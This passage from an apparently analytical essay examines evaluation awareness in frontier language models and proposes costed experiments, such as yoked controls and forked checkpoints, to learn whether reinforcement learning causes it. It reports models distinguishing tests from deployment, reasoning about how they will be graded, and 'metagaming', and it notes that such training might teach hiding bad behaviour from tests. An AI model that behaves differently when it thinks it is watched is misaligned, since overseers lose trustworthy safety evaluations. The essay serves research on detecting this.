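The 2026 models give further reason to distinguish between a model saying it is being tested and recognising that it is. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic as finding less verbalised awareness than in Opus 4.5, but also evidence that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, with only modest effects on its behaviour.

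*Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports two results that concern recognition more directly. Opus 4.8's activations indicated awareness of being graded in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the model distinguished real deployment data from synthetic recreations 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. This increase is better evidence of growing ability than a count of remarks, but it can't show that reinforcement learning was responsible, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

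Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests substantially more than earlier models. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports nontrivial awareness in about 6% of transcripts from an automated audit, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. Anthropic also compared two measures that don't rely on spontaneous remarks. Researchers used probes to read evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and they asked the model at the end of a transcript how likely the transcript was to be a synthetic evaluation.

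Anthropic used probes and the model's own ratings to measure evaluation awareness in real coding sessions, some on-policy for Sonnet 5 and some off-policy. The off-policy sessions scored higher than the on-policy ones on the probes but lower on the model's ratings. An experiment that tested each arm on transcripts from a different author could therefore find a positive or negative effect, depending on the measure. One precaution would be to test every arm on the same transcripts, all written by a model that supplied none of the training data.

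Frontier runs can also go wrong in ways that affect a comparison. Anthropic notes that the Sonnet 5 training run showed signs of being unhealthy in its second half, which may partly explain some of the model's results on factual questions. With only one run per model, a reader can't tell whether such a problem also affected evaluation awareness.

### Compute and model size

None of these documents includes the kind of matched comparison described in the previous sections, and nobody appears to have published one for a frontier model. The most obvious reason is the cost of computing.

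Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out the update. For one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in the pretraining study by Tice and colleagues, this gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

The run took about 20,000 H100 hours. An outside estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 22,000 times as many. The Olmo 3 budget works out at roughly $2 per GPU-hour. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of operations, a single arm would cost:

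| One arm, trained from scratch | Operations | H100 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 million | $4 million |
| The estimated total for Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 440 million | $880 million |

Better chips would lower the last figure, but nobody is likely to train a frontier model several times for this purpose. If every run were pretrained separately, the 12 runs that the factorial design needs for its main effects would cost nearly $500,000 at the smallest size and nearly $50 million at the middle one.

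Many research groups can afford $40,000, so cost is a poor explanation for the lack of smaller experiments. The problem is that a negative result would be hard to interpret, because a very small model might be too small to benefit from on-policy training. The smallest chat models, for example, showed almost no entropy gap on their own text. A well-matched positive result in a small model would still show that feedback can cause situational awareness.

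### Access to rollouts and checkpoints

A researcher needs the rollouts, their rewards, and a suitable model to train on them to build a yoked control for a frontier run, and also needs checkpoints from during the run to find out when awareness appeared. OpenAI has published graphs and selected passages from o3's reasoning, which isn't enough for either purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the company takes snapshots throughout training but reports results for the final one unless it says otherwise. Even the Allen Institute, which published the rest of Olmo 3's data, didn't release the answers from RLVR.

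Outside testers sometimes get early access to a model, but only to test it, not to retrain it. The UK AI Security Institute received a snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and a system card from the same month included its preliminary findings. That is enough time to count the model's remarks about being tested, but an experiment on what causes those remarks would also need access to the weights and training data.

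Companies also have limited access to each other's models. Anthropic says in the Sonnet 4.5 system card that it generally doesn't have the reasoning text of other developers' models, so it couldn't tell how much evaluation awareness affected its comparisons with them. Developers have a commercial reason to keep such text private. The Olmo team trained a model on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and competitors could do the same with o3's rollouts.

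### Contaminated controls

The model that generated a control arm's training data may have learned from its own outputs, as DeepSeek-R1 had, and its data may carry the effects of that training into the control arm. The same problem arises with the six language models that wrote Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents, among them GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Frontier training data make a clean control even less likely. Claude Opus 5 was trained partly on synthetic data from other models, and its knowledge cutoff is May 2026, two months after OpenAI published its study of metagaming. The model could therefore have read about o3's remarks on alignment tests and earlier system cards' discussion of evaluation awareness, but there is no public information on whether it did.

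Contamination of this sort makes an effect harder to detect. Suppose training on its own outputs raises a model's score by 5 points, but the control arm gets half of this gain from the model that wrote its data. The measured difference is then only 2.5 points. Because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, the experiment needs about 12 runs per cell instead of about 3. An experimenter who planned for 3 could easily get a null result.

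### Little to gain from a worse model

A company that trains a large model usually wants to release it or learn how to improve the next one. Some arms of this experiment would probably produce models that are worse at their tasks, since training on answers the model didn't write tends to cause more forgetting. A model trained to be more aware of tests would also be less useful, because the company would trust its safety results less. Anthropic removed several suspected causes together from Opus 4.5's training, which was reasonable for a company trying to produce a better model, but it gave up the chance to find out which one mattered.

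Another objection is that deliberately training a model to recognise tests could be unsafe, because the model may learn to hide bad behaviour from them. This seems a weak reason not to run the experiment on small models that nobody intends to deploy. The objection is stronger for a frontier model with access to a company's systems, although the arms of interest would get ordinary reinforcement learning, not special training in evading tests.

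Companies have their own reasons to want the answer, so I find the argument from incentives less convincing than it first appears. Anthropic called Sonnet 4.5's behaviour an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic, and its attempt to reduce awareness in Opus 4.5 only partly worked. Knowing whether the cause was training scenarios, reward or on-policy data would help a company decide what to remove next. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add a reason not to wait, since they want to check new detection methods against models' written reasoning while that reasoning still shows metagaming.

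### Forking an existing model

Much of the cost disappears if researchers copy a finished base model, or a later checkpoint, and give each copy a different final stage. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters, which is large enough to show a clear entropy gap. Suppose that it answers 100,000 prompts eight times each, at 5,000 tokens per answer. That makes 4 billion tokens. Training on them takes

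6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ operations

or about 1,500 H100 hours at the efficiency that Tice and colleagues achieved. Writing the answers takes two operations per parameter per token, a third as many. But models write one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. If generation were ten times less efficient than training, it would add about 4,900 hours.

The active arm would then take about 6,400 hours and a yoked arm about 1,500, because the yoked model reuses existing answers. A full crossover with two active and two yoked arms would need about 16,000 hours, or $32,000, which is less than the cost of pretraining one small model. Three repeats would cost under $100,000. The actual figures would depend on answer length and grading costs, but the total would be far below $880 million.

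A late fork answers the objection about cost fairly well and the one about size in part, but it doesn't remove what the base model has already learned. If pretraining text and earlier stages have taught a model nearly everything that a test measures, training after the fork can add little. A null result would then show only that *more* on-policy training made no difference. If Kulveit's guess that feedback has its largest effect during pretraining is correct, a late fork would be particularly likely to miss that effect.

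A company could adapt the same idea to a production run. It would save the rollouts and rewards, then train a fork of its previous model on them. To complete the crossover, it would also have to train both models on the previous model's rollouts.

### Open model families and unpublished ablations

Open models mostly solve the access problem. Researchers can start from Olmo 3's base, SFT or DPO checkpoint and use the published code to regenerate the missing reinforcement learning answers. Starting from the base model, as the RL-Zero version does, would avoid habits learned in SFT. However, these models are smaller and less capable than frontier ones, and their pretraining data already contain text by chatbots. A result from them would be evidence about a mechanism, but the size of the effect in frontier models would remain uncertain.

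Companies could also publish more about experiments they have already done. Schoen and Nitishinskaya mention in a footnote that reasoning about the reward process increased when OpenAI gave safety-trained models further capabilities training, though they hadn't investigated this in depth. Anthropic knows what it added to Opus 4.5's training between the early snapshot and the final model. It could publish a graph of evaluation awareness by snapshot, next to a list of what the model was learning at each point, to let others check its hypothesis about users' motives.

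Such results would have limits, because a company can choose which experiments to publish, and outsiders couldn't repeat them. The company could reduce the problem of selective publication by settling on its measures and registering its predictions before a run began.

The easiest useful comparison would require no new training. OpenAI presumably has, or could reconstruct, the rewards for o3's attempts at each training prompt. For prompts where only some attempts contained metagaming, it could report how much higher or lower the advantage of those attempts was, on average, than that of the others. A clearly higher advantage would support the reward-selection explanation, though thorough reasoning might lead both to considering the grader and to solving the problem. If the difference were close to zero, a defender of reward selection would have to explain why metagaming spread anyway.
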